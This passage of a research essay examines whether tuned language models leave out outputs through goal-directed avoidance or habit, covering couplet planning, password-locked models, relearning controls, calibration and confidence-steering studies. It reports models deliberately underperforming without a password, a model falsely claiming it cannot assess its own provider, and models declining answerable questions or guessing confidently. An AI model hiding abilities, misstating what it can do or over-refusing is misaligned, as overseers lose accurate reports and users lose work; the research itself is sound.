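When Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen models the wrong article, the best ones still went on to the planned word 30 to 40% of the time, even though it no longer fitted. On the sentences about animals, small models usually gave the right number after the wrong verb, as in "there are 1 dog". The two largest models did so much less often, apparently because they chose a number that agreed with the verb. The small models kept the original number more often only because they were less sensitive to grammar, so reaching the same answer after a disturbance can be a sign of less skill rather than a stronger goal.

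Hanna and Ameisen found little backward planning in couplets. Steering the larger Qwen models towards a new rhyme worked about 40% of the time and changed the words in the middle of the line. But those new words made the new rhyme no more likely than the original words did. The models seem to begin the second line with little preparation. Near the end of that line, features that detect the approaching line break make the model retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line. Amplifying these features early in the line made most of the models rhyme more than two tokens too soon.

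This partly conflicts with Maar and colleagues, who found backward planning in every model they tested, including Qwen models. But the two tests measure different things. A line can lead up to one rhyme more often than chance and still allow another, so the Qwen models may plan weakly or only for the last few words. Hanna and Ameisen did find occasional features that prepared short phrases such as "in the night".

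Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested 14 models from three families to find the position that holds the plan. They ran a model on a line ending in "fright" and on the same line ending in "fear", then copied the activations at one position from the second run into the first. If the model now rhymed with "fear", the activations at that position had helped determine the rhyme.

In the largest models of all three families, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break, but only Gemma 3 27B used the information there. Copying activations at its line break from one prompt to another redirected the rhyme in up to 63% of attempts. The uncertainty range is wide (48 to 78%) because the test used only five pairs of prompts. Every other model depended on the last word of the first line. These included Llama 3.1 70B, which is more than twice as large as Gemma 3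 27B, so size alone is evidently not enough to make a model plan at the line break.

For most models, Maar and colleagues could steer the rhyme effectively only at the last word of the first line. Changing the activations there may do little more than change the sound that the model looks up later, as if the line had ended differently. If so, the redirected rhyme would not show that the model had chosen a word in advance. The evidence from Haiku is stronger because the features at its line break represented particular words that were not yet in the text.

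All these models are much less capable than the strongest ones of 2026. If planning increases with ability, as most of the results suggest, current models may plan more often and further ahead.

### Was the plan a way to avoid risk?

Finding a clear plan does not explain why the model chose it. Haiku may have chosen "rabbit" because the first line mentioned a carrot, because the phrase was more familiar, or because the other endings seemed likely to turn out badly. Only the last would be goal-directed avoidance. A model could also avoid risky words one at a time without planning ahead.

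To find out, researchers would have to change how risky a word seems without changing how familiar it is. They could start with a model that plans at the line break, such as Gemma 3 27B, and invent two nouns that rhyme with each other. They would train two copies of the model on documents that use both nouns equally often. In the first copy's documents, writers would keep misusing one noun and readers would complain, while in the second copy's documents this would happen with the other noun. The documents would contain no poems, and neither copy would receive any reward for its choices.

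Both copies would then complete couplets in which either noun would rhyme. The researchers would check that each copy assigned the two nouns about equal probability in ordinary prose, and look at which noun it represented at the line break. If the avoidance explanation is right, each copy should plan for the noun that caused no trouble in its documents. If the habit explanation is right, the copies should not differ systematically, because neither noun is more familiar.

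A difference could still come from predicting what a careful writer would do, so the researchers would have to run the same test on the base model. If the base model showed the same preference, tuning would not have created it. They would also have to find the activations that represent the risk and suppress them just before the plan forms. If the tuned model then again chose the two nouns about equally often, its estimate of risk had been shaping the plan.

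## Is the missing ability gone or only unused?

Goal-directed avoidance or trained habit can explain why a tuned model leaves out some kind of text only if the model could still write it. If tuning had destroyed ChatGPT's ability to write poems without rhyme, that loss would be enough to explain the rhymes. Researchers therefore have to show that an ability survives before they ask why the model doesn't use it.

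### What "can" means for a language model

A good pianist may play badly on a broken piano without having forgotten how to play. Linguists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, what someone does on a given occasion. This distinction is harder to apply to a language model because its performance changes with every prompt. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) mentions models that gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

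By one definition, a model exhibits a capability when it responds well across a representative set of inputs, and possesses it when some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A reasonable prompt must not supply the ability itself. To test whether a model can translate French words into English, one could ask it to imitate a professional translator, but not paste a French–English dictionary into the prompt.

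This definition supports Gwern's rule that samples can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. A model's own statements about its abilities can't settle whether an ability is gone or only unused either. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (Lee, 2025) describes an 86-turn conversation in which a tuned model readily analysed other companies but repeatedly claimed it could not evaluate its own provider. This is only an illustration, since it covers one conversation with one model.

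Successes need checking too, since davinci-002 may have written an unrhymed poem only because it seldom rhymes. If it was following the request, its output should change when the task changes and keep its form when only the wording does. For example, it should rhyme when asked for a rhymed poem, and requests for "an unrhymed poem" and "a poem without rhyme" should both produce unrhymed poems.

If we count only successes that come from attempts, the success rate is a product:

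$$P(\text{success})=P(\text{attempt})\times P(\text{success}\mid\text{attempt})$$

Suppose a base model attempts free verse on 80% of prompts and succeeds in 87.5% of those attempts, so it succeeds on 70% of prompts overall. Its tuned version succeeds on only 10%. Avoidance or habit could explain the drop if the tuned model attempts free verse on only about 11% of prompts but writes it as well as before. Capability loss could also explain it if the model still attempts free verse on 80% of prompts but succeeds in only 12.5% of those attempts.

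In practice, it is hard to measure how often a model attempts something separately from how well it does when it tries. A twelve-line poem with two rhymes, for example, could be a failed attempt at free verse or a poor attempt at a ballad. Tuning might also suppress attempts so completely that no prompt produces one. Someone who can only prompt that model might as well say that it lacks the ability, though further training might show that the ability is intact.

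### From a new wording to new training

Researchers can try to bring out an ability in several ways, from rewording the prompt to changing the model's parameters. In general, larger changes make a failure stronger evidence that the ability is gone, but make a success weaker evidence that it was only unused.

If rewording the prompt gets a tuned model to produce the missing output, the model already had the ability, and capability loss cannot be the whole explanation. Rewording worked when GPT-4 wrote an unrhymed poem after a question about what makes a good response, though this result rests on very few trials. If rewording fails, that is only weak evidence that the ability is gone, because the right wording may be hard to find.

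Worked examples in the prompt show the model what kind of answer the user wants. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) put three example questions with answers before each question they asked the base model Llama 2 7B. On contested yes-or-no questions, the examples raised its average helpfulness score from GPT-4 from 2.21 to 4.00 out of 5. The tuned version, Llama 2 Chat, scored 4.78 without examples. Three answers on other subjects could hardly have taught the base model the facts it used, so most of the improvement must have come from what it already knew.

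However, examples can also give a model an ability it did not have before, as thirty poems in a newly invented metre might. Failure with many examples is stronger evidence that an ability is gone than failure with one instruction, but it is not conclusive. GPT-4 failed in this way when its imitations of Whitman mostly rhymed despite 17 examples in the prompt.

Drawing many samples can reveal an ability that rarely shows. If each sample succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ samples is

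$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a model succeeds 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success is 63% in 100 samples and 95% in 300. If 300 samples contain no success, the rate is probably below 1%. But ten random guesses on a question with four options include the right answer 94% of the time, so researchers have to compare the model's success rate with chance. Also, whoever picks out the one good poem from 300 supplies a judgement that the model may lack.

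Steering does not change a model's parameters, so if adding a vector makes a tuned model write good free verse, the parts of the network needed for free verse must still work. This inference holds only if the vector does not itself supply the answer, as a vector for one particular word might. A failed steering attempt is hard to interpret because the researchers may have chosen the wrong layer, position or strength. In the experiments on couplets, most models responded well to steering at only one position.

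Brief further training, the strongest of these methods, changes the model's parameters. It can bring out an ability that no known prompt reaches, so failure to restore an ability this way is the best evidence that it is gone. If the model does gain the ability, the result is more ambiguous than with any other method, because the training may have taught it something new.

### Teaching or uncovering?

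A control model can distinguish a lost ability from an unused one. In an invented example, a base model writes acceptable free verse on 70% of prompts and its tuned version on 10%. The base model's score shows that the ability existed before tuning. Researchers then train the tuned version on 20 unrhymed poems, and it succeeds on 65% of prompts about new subjects.

To find out how much a model can learn from 20 poems, the researchers need a comparable model without the ability. They could make one by removing unrhymed verse from the pretraining text and then tuning the model in the same way. This control also starts at 10%, and the same 20 poems raise it to 15%, a gain of 5 percentage points compared with 55 for the original tuned model. Most of the original model's gain must therefore come from something it already had. If each model answered 100 test prompts, the standard error of the 50-point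 gap between them would be about 6 points, so chance could not plausibly explain the gap.

Other results would support different conclusions. In every row of this table, both models start at 10%.

| Tuned model after 20 examples | Control after 20 examples | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 15% | The ability survived tuning |
| 35% | 15% | Tuning damaged part of the ability, or the examples brought out only part of it |
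| 17% | 15% | Tuning destroyed the ability, or the examples failed to bring it out |
| 65% | 60% | None, because the examples teach the task to any model |

If tuning had destroyed the ability, the tuned model should keep learning at the same pace as the control. For instance, after 2,000 examples, it might succeed on 66% of prompts and the control on 64%. Confirming such a small gap requires more than 100 prompts per model. With 100 prompts each and scores of 17% and 15%, the gap is uncertain by about 10 points in either direction.

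The base model should receive the same 20 examples. If its score rose from 70% to 90%, the tuned model's 65% would be 25 points lower instead of 5, and some of the ability might be gone after all.

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) used this kind of control in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They trained small models on simple children's stories, some with a plot twist, and then tuned them in several ways to stop writing twists. Finally, they trained the models to write twists again. The control model's pretraining data contained no twists.

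In four of the six tuned versions, 31 to 69% of stories still had twists before the final training, so the tuning had not removed the behaviour. The other two versions are more informative because they and the control all started at 12%. After 30 training steps, these two had reached 56% and 44%, and the control 31%. After 300 steps, they were at 69% and 81%, and the control was at 44%. By 3,000 steps the control had caught up, at 81%, so a test run only at that point would have shown no difference between relearning and learning.

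Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from a small number of stories. A gap like the one between 44% and 31% could therefore be due to chance. The models' prediction errors are better evidence. Within 30 to 300 steps, the tuned models predicted stories with twists better than the control ever did.

### Abilities that researchers hid on purpose

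With most tuned models, nobody knows in advance whether the ability is still there. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by training models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. For programming problems, a model with 7 billion parameters imitated one with about 1 billion. Because the models answered well with the password, the researchers knew the ability was present and could measure how much of it each method recovered without the password.

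On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, training on a single good solution often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains little information. Training on one kind of problem usually restored performance on others, even when each kind had its own password. In two of the four tasks, training on the weak model's answers slightly improved accuracy. Poor answers are unlikely to have taught the model to do better, so they probably brought out an ability it already had.

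The researchers also tried training the locked model without examples, by rewarding correct answers. The results depended on how well the model did at the start. In mathematics, the locked model imitated such a weak model that its correct answers were too rare for the training to reinforce, and the results were poor. This kind of training might work poorly for the same reason on a tuned model that almost never writes free verse, even if it could write free verse well.

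These locks may have been unusually easy to undo, because most of them were added by a short period of tuning on a finished model. In a toy task with very small models, Greenblatt and colleagues found that locks built in from the start of training took two to four times as many examples to undo, though the number was still small. They also warn that specifically training their models to be good at the hidden task may have made the ability easier to find than one that a model hides for some other reason.

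### What tuning changes inside a model

Jain and colleagues looked for surviving abilities inside models as well as in their outputs. In one experiment, they trained a small model to count how often the letter "a" appears in a string. They then tuned it to count "b" in strings that always had one more "b" than "a", so the model could give the right answer by counting "a" and adding one.

When "b" had been rare in pretraining, the model seems to have learned this shortcut. It did badly on strings without the pattern, but a probe could still read the number of "a"s from its intermediate activations. With a low learning rate (the size of each training step), removing 5 to 15 neurons restored much of its ability to count "a". The researchers chose those neurons because removing them helped, but removing so few is unlikely to have taught the model to count. They call the added part a "wrapper",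 a small change on top of an ability that remains.

The deletion result is stronger evidence than the probe, because a model may contain information that it cannot use in its answers. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (Chen, Lian and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in a small untuned model of Classical Chinese. The model's perplexity was 2.4 times as high on invented historical events as on real ones, so its probabilities reflected the difference. Yet it used phrases such as "I do not know" less often in answers to unfamiliar questions (3.5%) than in answers to familiar ones (8.3%).

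Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied preference training directly. They used DPO to make GPT-2 medium, an early base model, less likely to produce insults and obscenities. Each layer of the model contains a block that adds up a large number of stored vectors:

$$\sum_i \sigma(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

Here $x$ is the current activation vector, and $v_i$ is a stored vector that makes certain words more likely. The product $x\cdot k_i$ measures how well $x$ matches a pattern $k_i$, and $\sigma$ returns roughly zero when that product is well below zero. A vector that promotes swear words therefore affects the output only when $x$ matches its pattern. Lee and colleagues identified such vectors and confirmed their role by subtracting them, which made the output less toxic.

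After DPO, the average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The vectors that promoted toxic words had barely changed, but many small changes across the layers had shifted the activations so that they matched the toxic patterns less. If the match fell from 2 to −2, for example, the vector's weight in the sum would drop from nearly 2 to almost zero. Lee and colleagues could make the model toxic again by reactivating the vectors.

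Every parameter vector in the model had stayed almost the same, and an ability can depend on many parts working together, so the unchanged vectors alone would not prove that the ability survived. Reactivation is better evidence because it shows that the old parts still produce the old behaviour. But producing obscenities takes little skill, so the result may not apply to an ability such as writing good free verse.

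Lee and colleagues describe a shift in activations that training built into the tuned model's layers. The shift keeps the model away from toxic words without any estimate of how a grader would score them. This fits the trained-habit explanation at least as well as the avoidance explanation, even though their statement that the model "bypasses" the toxic regions sounds like avoidance.

### Was the missing text worth keeping?

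A tuned model may leave out some text because it has learned to give better answers. Lake and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B's and Llama 2 Chat's answers to open-ended questions. The tuned model's answers shared more words with each other than the base model's did, which is consistent with other studies of mode collapse. But the tuned answers were also much longer and often combined points that the base model had spread over several answers. On contested questions, the base model usually argued for either yes or no, while the tuned model usually presented both sides.

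When a base model's answer contained information that the tuned answer lacked, GPT-4 generally rated the base answer as unhelpful. Tuning therefore seems to have removed little that a user would miss on these questions. But GPT-4 is itself a tuned model and might undervalue unusual answers. The finding also applies less well to creative writing, because one long poem cannot replace ten different ones.

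Lake and colleagues then tested whether prompts could make base models write like their tuned versions. Given worked examples and hints about which words to use, Llama 2 and Mistral base models produced responses that were as similar to the tuned responses as the tuned responses were to one another. This suggests that tuning mostly selects from what a base model can already do, but the experiment didn't test whether tuning also removes abilities. That would require trying to bring out the base model's abilities in the tuned model. The hints also supplied some of the content, a little like the dictionary in the translation example.

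### Signs of real loss

Some evidence suggests lasting damage. InstructGPT's drops in test scores look like forgetting, since updates on pretraining text made them much smaller. Li and colleagues also could not fully restore RLHF models' next-token prediction with further training.

Jain and colleagues also found larger changes in some conditions. When models learned the shortcut at a higher learning rate, a probe recovered less of their original counting ability. These models needed about 3,000 training steps to count "a" perfectly again, while a control that had learned to count only "b" needed 4,500 and a higher learning rate. The tuned models therefore had an advantage over the control, but a smaller one than models in which "b" had been common during pretraining, which recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps.

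Incomplete recovery doesn't prove that an ability is lost. In one of Greenblatt and colleagues' tasks, a password-locked model had to explain what was wrong with a piece of code. Training it on good reference explanations left it well short of its performance with the password, but training it on explanations from the strong model it had learned to imitate brought it very close to that level. The model still had the ability, but the reference explanations were probably too different from anything it would have written to bring it out.

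The free-verse experiment therefore needs another control before anyone can conclude that tuning destroyed the ability. Researchers could train the base model to write free verse only when the prompt contains a password, then train it on the same 20 poems without the password. If this model started writing free verse without the password and the tuned model still didn't write any, that would show the poems can restore a hidden ability, and it would be more likely that the tuned model had lost its own.

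The direct evidence that abilities survive comes mainly from small models and brief tuning. Developers now train models for much longer after pretraining, and the effect of the learning rate suggests that bigger changes to the parameters can do more damage. An ability that survives tuning in GPT-2 or Llama 2 could therefore still be lost in a 2026 model.

### Why recovery does not reveal a goal

When a tuned model regains an ability much faster than a suitable control learns it, tuning cannot have destroyed all of that ability. But fast recovery doesn't show whether the model was avoiding an output it was unsure of or had just formed a habit of producing something else. Training on 20 unrhymed poems would weaken a habit of rhyming, and it could also lead a model that avoided free verse as risky to treat it as safe. In either case, the model would attempt free verse more often and its success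 rate would rise.

The password-locked models show that a model can leave an ability unused without having learned to avoid low scores. Greenblatt and colleagues trained them to imitate weak answers when the password was missing, and no grader penalised them for answering well without it. Preference training could create a similar habit, in which an ordinary request for a poem triggers weak answers as the missing password does.

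## Does a model's own uncertainty change what it chooses to do?

Unlike a trained habit, goal-directed avoidance requires the model to have an internal signal of how likely an output is to go badly, and to use that signal when choosing what to output. Factual questions are the easiest place to look for both, because researchers can check each answer and let the model decline.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its answers are right as often as its confidence implies. Suppose a base model answers 100 questions. It gives 50 of its answers a probability of 90% each, and 45 of those are right. It gives the other 50 a probability of 60% each, and 30 are right, so its confidence matches its accuracy in both groups. After tuning, it gives the same answers with 99% confidence in the first group and 90% in the second. It is now overconfident, especially in the second group.

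Expected calibration error (ECE) measures this by sorting answers into groups by confidence and averaging the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in group $m$, $N$ is the total number of answers, and acc and conf are the group's accuracy and average confidence. In the example, the ECE is 0 before tuning and $0.5\cdot 0.09+0.5\cdot 0.30=0.195$ after.

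The tuned model is still more confident in the group where it is more often right. AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the example, AUROC is 0.70 both before and after tuning. The base model could decline the less reliable questions by declining whenever its confidence is below 75%, and the tuned model could decline the same questions with a threshold of 95%. A poorly calibrated model can therefore still use its confidence to make choices.

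### What tuning does to confidence

In the best-known result, from OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, GPT-4's expected calibration error (ECE) on part of MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, rose from 0.007 before RLHF to 0.074 after it. Newer models can still be better calibrated than older ones. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that when GPT-4 gave an answer to a medical licensing question a probability of about 96%, the answer was right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers at a similar confidence were right only 55% of the time. That comparison does not isolate the effect of RLHF, because the two models differ in many other ways.

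*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the base and tuned versions of six open-weight models on MMLU. Given the same plain prompt, the base models had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.062 and the tuned models 0.193. The tuned models' average rose to 0.220 when they received the questions in their usual chat format. Accuracy improved by about 5 percentage points overall. Calibration worsened much more in some models than in others, with ECE rising from 0.057 to 0.109 in Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.062 to 0.421 in Gemma 3 4B.

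It is less clear which stage of tuning causes the miscalibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three models from the Mistral 7B lineage and found that the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated and the version with only instruction tuning was less so. But in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025), instruction tuning alone made open models visibly overconfident, whichever dataset their developers had used. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that supervised training can repair calibration that reinforcement learning has degraded in a Qwen3 model. The training data in that study covered the same tasks as the test and included examples of self-evaluation, so these results may conflict more because of the training data than the training method.

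Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that tuned models are more confident in an answer that appears to be their own. They showed each model a question with a proposed answer, either in the model's own turn of the conversation or in the user's, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. Confidence averaged 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer was in the model's turn, depending on how they measured it. They tested all four options for each question, so three-quarters of the answers attributed to the model were wrong, and many were not ones it would have chosen. A model wary of its own mistakes would be unlikely to become more confident in an answer just because the answer appeared in its own turn.

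A model can have a signal of its own uncertainty before any tuning. Chen and colleagues found that their untuned model of Classical Chinese became better during training at telling real events from invented ones. On a small set of prompts, its perplexity on the invented events rose from 1.21 to 1.50 times its perplexity on the real ones. The share of its answers containing a phrase of doubt fluctuated between about 2 and 8%, with no upward trend. They also tested seven English and Japanese models, and none expressed doubt in a way that tracked what it knew.

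### The opt-out test

Animals cannot report how sure they are, so researchers let them decline a test. In a typical experiment, a rat hears a tone and indicates whether it was short or long. A right answer earns six food pellets and a wrong one earns nothing, but the rat can also skip the test for a guaranteed three. If $p$ is its chance of being right, taking the test earns $6p$ pellets on average, so the rat should skip whenever $p$ is below 50%.

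If the rat has some access to its own uncertainty, it should skip mainly tones of middling length. It should also do better on tests it chooses to take than on the same tests when it cannot skip them. However, a rat might learn to skip middling tones simply because they have seldom earned a reward, without any sense of being unsure. Telling avoidance from habit in a language model is much the same problem. Researchers therefore look for choices that follow the subject's own chance of success more closely than they follow visible features of the question.

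Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, adapted the test for language models. In his Delegate Game, a model sees how well a teammate did on earlier questions. It then answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, aiming to maximise the team's score. Ackerman had already tested the model on the same questions, so he could check whether it delegated the ones it tended to get wrong. He controlled for visible signs of difficulty, such as a question's topic and length.

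The correlation between a model's earlier success on a question and its decision to answer never exceeded 0.3 across 17 models and four sets of science and general-knowledge questions. This is a demanding measure, since a model can be confident and wrong. For models whose token probabilities were available, Ackerman also compared the decision with the entropy of the earlier answer. That correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model, which explains only about a quarter of the variation left after the controls. Recent models generally did better than older ones.

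The models often relied more on how difficult a question looked than on their own uncertainty. A model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer, combined with the visible features of the question, often predicted delegation just as well as its own uncertainty did. Several models tended to delegate questions with numerical answers, although they had done better than average on them. Some rarely delegated even to a teammate with a perfect record, and OpenAI's models tended to answer rather than delegate in all but one comparison. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model to raise its team's accuracy above that of the better member, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the question sets.

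A second game comes closer to testing avoidance. Ackerman told a model that its earlier answer to a question was wrong, without showing it the answer, and asked for a different one. To do this well, the model must anticipate what it would say and then say something else. After adjusting for changes that also occurred with a neutral prompt, he found that the best models changed their answers at most about half as often as they should have. Some current models therefore have a limited ability to avoid an output they would otherwise have produced. Ackerman tested no base models, so the games cannot show whether tuning created this ability.

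### Raising and lowering confidence

Confidence could correlate with a model's choices without affecting them. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether it affects them by changing confidence directly. First, GPT-4o answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each and got 63.7% right. They measured its confidence from its token probabilities, which were so extreme that calibrating them required a temperature of 4.1. With only two options, that temperature turns a confidence of 99% into about 75%.

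The researchers then offered a fifth option, to decline, and GPT-4o chose it 56.6% of the time. Its confidence in the first round predicted whether it would decline much better than the question's difficulty or wording did. A rise of 10 percentage points in confidence lowered the chance of declining by about 12 points. But accuracy on the questions it still answered rose only to 69.1%, so it declined many questions it could have answered correctly. The researchers encouraged declining by warning in the prompt that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one, and that it was better to be safe than sorry.

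Kumaran and colleagues tested for a causal effect by steering Gemma 3 27B. They computed a steering vector by taking the model's average activations on 25 questions where it strongly preferred an answer to declining, and subtracting its average activations on 25 where that preference was weak. Gemma declined 28.2% of the questions without steering, 66.5% with the vector subtracted at full strength, and 7.0% with it added.

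The effect is large, but the vector may represent more than confidence. The researchers chose the questions by the margin between Gemma's best answer and the option to decline, so the vector also captured Gemma's tendency to decline. They attribute 67% of the effect to changes in confidence, but they measured those changes by the same margin. Because Gemma always chose its most probable option, that margin almost entirely determines whether it declines.

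A follow-up experiment avoids part of this problem. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) asked Gemma 4 31B to rate its confidence in each answer before telling it that it could withdraw answers. He built a vector from the answers with the highest and lowest ratings and removed the part it shared with confidence based on token probabilities. Steering towards low confidence made Gemma withdraw more answers. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, possibly because Gemma withdrew only about 15% of its answers without steering.

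*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) found that adding vectors derived from declining changed how often Qwen3-4B declined. It also tested random vectors, because adding any large vector might disrupt a model enough to change its choices, and these had no effect. The effective vectors came from declining itself, so the result shows that researchers can steer the choice but not that uncertainty normally controls it.

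Kumaran's measurements also raise doubts about what the signal represents. In eight models, including four that reason at length before answering, stated confidence predicted whether a model would withdraw an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, by an average of 0.16 AUROC. Confidence based on token probabilities showed no reliable difference. In Gemma 4, a probe on the activations just after an answer had an AUROC of 0.94 for predicting whether the model would later withdraw the answer, but only 0.66 for predicting whether it was correct.

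Kumaran concludes that stated confidence reflects a readiness to stand behind an answer more than an estimate of its truth. This partly supports the avoidance explanation, because an internal state that forms before the model is offered a choice later influences that choice. But the state might reflect how well a rater would receive the answer, or only a habit of treating some kinds of answer as presentable. The experiments cannot distinguish these possibilities because they attached no reward or penalty to the model's decision.

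Kumaran and colleagues came closest to varying the stakes when they told models to decline if their confidence was below a stated threshold. GPT-4o declined more often as the threshold rose, but it was much more cautious than the instruction required. At a threshold of 46%, it declined half the time even when it was 80% confident. Gemma 3 rarely declined with the original wording, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that worked best. A model that simply follows instructions would also respond to a threshold, so these results are not yet evidence that the consequences of being wrong affect whether a model declines.

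### Recognising a name

The Anthropic researchers who found planned rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku also traced what determines whether it answers some factual questions. Haiku answered basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined when asked the same about Michael Batkin, an invented name. The researchers found that features for declining are active by default when a user asks a question, and that features for a familiar name or a known answer suppress them. When they activated the known-answer features for Batkin, Haiku answered that he played chess.

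The same mechanism can explain some of the model's mistakes. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. Recognizing his name had apparently suppressed its tendency to decline, although it did not know his papers well enough to answer. In such cases, the model's choice depends on how familiar the name is, which can differ from its confidence in the answer.

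Ferrando and colleagues (2024) found related features in Gemma 2 that distinguish people, films and places the model knows from ones it doesn't. They identified these in the base model, but changing the features' activity also changed whether the tuned version declined to answer. They suggest that tuning connected an existing signal to a new behaviour. This fits Chen and colleagues' results from untuned models.

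Something like uncertainty does affect what Haiku does. But the mechanism can work without predicting a score or what will happen if the model answers. Training could have produced it by rewarding refusals to questions about unfamiliar names, just as food rewards might teach a rat to skip middling tones. It is therefore better evidence that unfamiliarity triggers a habit than that the model represents risk and chooses a way to avoid it.

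### Incentives to guess

A study in *Nature* by Lexin Zhou and others (2024) found that larger and more heavily tuned models in the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families gave more correct answers but avoided fewer questions. Wrong answers that sounded sensible replaced many of the earlier non-answers. If tuning generally taught models to avoid what they are unsure of, better-tuned models should have declined more often. Size and tuning often changed together in these models, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

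The way that tests are marked may help to explain this. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites an argument by Kalai and colleagues (2025) that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $k$ points. If the chance of being right is $p$, guessing earns $p-(1-p)k$ on average, so it pays to guess when

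$$p>\frac{k}{1+k}$$

When the penalty for a wrong answer, $k$, is 0, as in most tests, even a 1% chance of being right makes guessing worthwhile. A penalty of 1 point raises the threshold to 50%, and 3 points raises it to 75%.

A model that chose its outputs to avoid low scores, rather than errors, would therefore guess under ordinary marking. A model that had learned guessing as a habit, from training that rewards it, would do the same, so confident wrong answers are not evidence for or against goal-directed avoidance. An opt-out test with a stated penalty would be more informative. Researchers could vary $k$ and check whether the model's threshold follows the formula on new kinds of question, without telling it when to decline. If the threshold did follow it, a fixed habit of declining unfamiliar questions could not explain the result, and the model would at least be weighing its uncertainty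 against the stakes.

### Hiding doubt

Tuned models can answer a question and still express doubt, but they seldom do. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models from the GPT, Llama 2 and Claude families. When they asked only for an answer, about 5% of the responses contained any expression of certainty or doubt. When they also asked for reasoning or a level of certainty, on average 20% of the responses were emphatic ("I'm certain it's") and 14% were hedged ("I think it's"). The emphatic answers were right 53% of the time and the hedged ones 32%, so the hedges carried some information about accuracy.

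Zhou and colleagues trace models' reluctance to express uncertainty to RLHF. The GPT-3 and Llama 2 base models hedged more often than they used emphatic language, as did OpenAI's supervised text-davinci-002. The RLHF-tuned versions used emphatic language more often than they hedged. To see why, the researchers tested a public reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant. They gave it questions such as "What is the capital of Palau?" with different ways of beginning a reply. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

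If these scores follow the earlier formula for human preferences, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings means a rater would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time. With a drift penalty weight $\beta$ of 1, the same gap would multiply the odds of a plain opening over a hedged one by about 360. Optimisation could therefore remove most hedges whether or not the model represented its own uncertainty. The replies in this test contained only the opening words, so the reward model was penalising the wording itself. But its training data probably included few such fragments, and the gap might be smaller for complete answers.

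The preferences used to train that reward model are much less one-sided. Zhou and colleagues found hedges in 5.02% of the responses that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Emphatic expressions were also slightly more common in rejected responses (2.95% versus 2.72%). Raters were therefore mildly biased against hedging but did not favour emphasis. Some of this bias may be reasonable, because hedged answers may be wrong more often and the comparison did not control for correctness. The reward model seems to have greatly amplified a small difference, unless the incomplete replies exaggerated how much it penalised hedging.

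### Declining, hiding doubt and falling back on the familiar

A language model that is unsure of the capital of Palau might decline to answer, name a city without hedging, or talk about Palau's beaches instead. Training with a reward model that penalises hedging makes an unhedged guess more likely, while rewarding refusals to questions about unknown people makes declining more likely. Neither kind of training requires the model to change the subject.

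The steering experiments and the circuit in Haiku are about declining to answer, and the OpenAssistant scores are about the appearance of doubt. Gwern's claim is about retreating to familiar content, since ChatGPT rhymed without declining his request or warning that it might fail. So although low confidence makes Gemma decline trivia questions, this is not evidence that uncertainty made ChatGPT rhyme.

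Researchers could test whether uncertainty makes a model fall back on rhyme by taking a low-confidence vector from factual questions and adding it while the same model writes poems that the user has asked it not to rhyme. If uncertainty has this effect, the poems should rhyme more often with this vector than with random vectors of the same size, and less often when the researchers steer towards high confidence. They would also have to check that the vector had not just made the model worse at following instructions, for example by asking for rhymed poems as well. If the amount of rhyme didn't change, uncertainty might still be the cause, because the model may represent its confidence about facts separately from its ability to write verse.

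## Do models act on what they believe is rewarded?

For avoidance to be goal-directed, a model must have a signal of its uncertainty and estimate how an output will be received, and that estimate must affect what it writes. The confidence experiments on GPT-4o and Gemma attached no reward to the models' choices, so they could not test for that effect. Højmark and colleagues test for it in coding tasks rather than poems, by changing what a model believes its grader rewards and measuring whether its behaviour changes too.

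### Models that look alike

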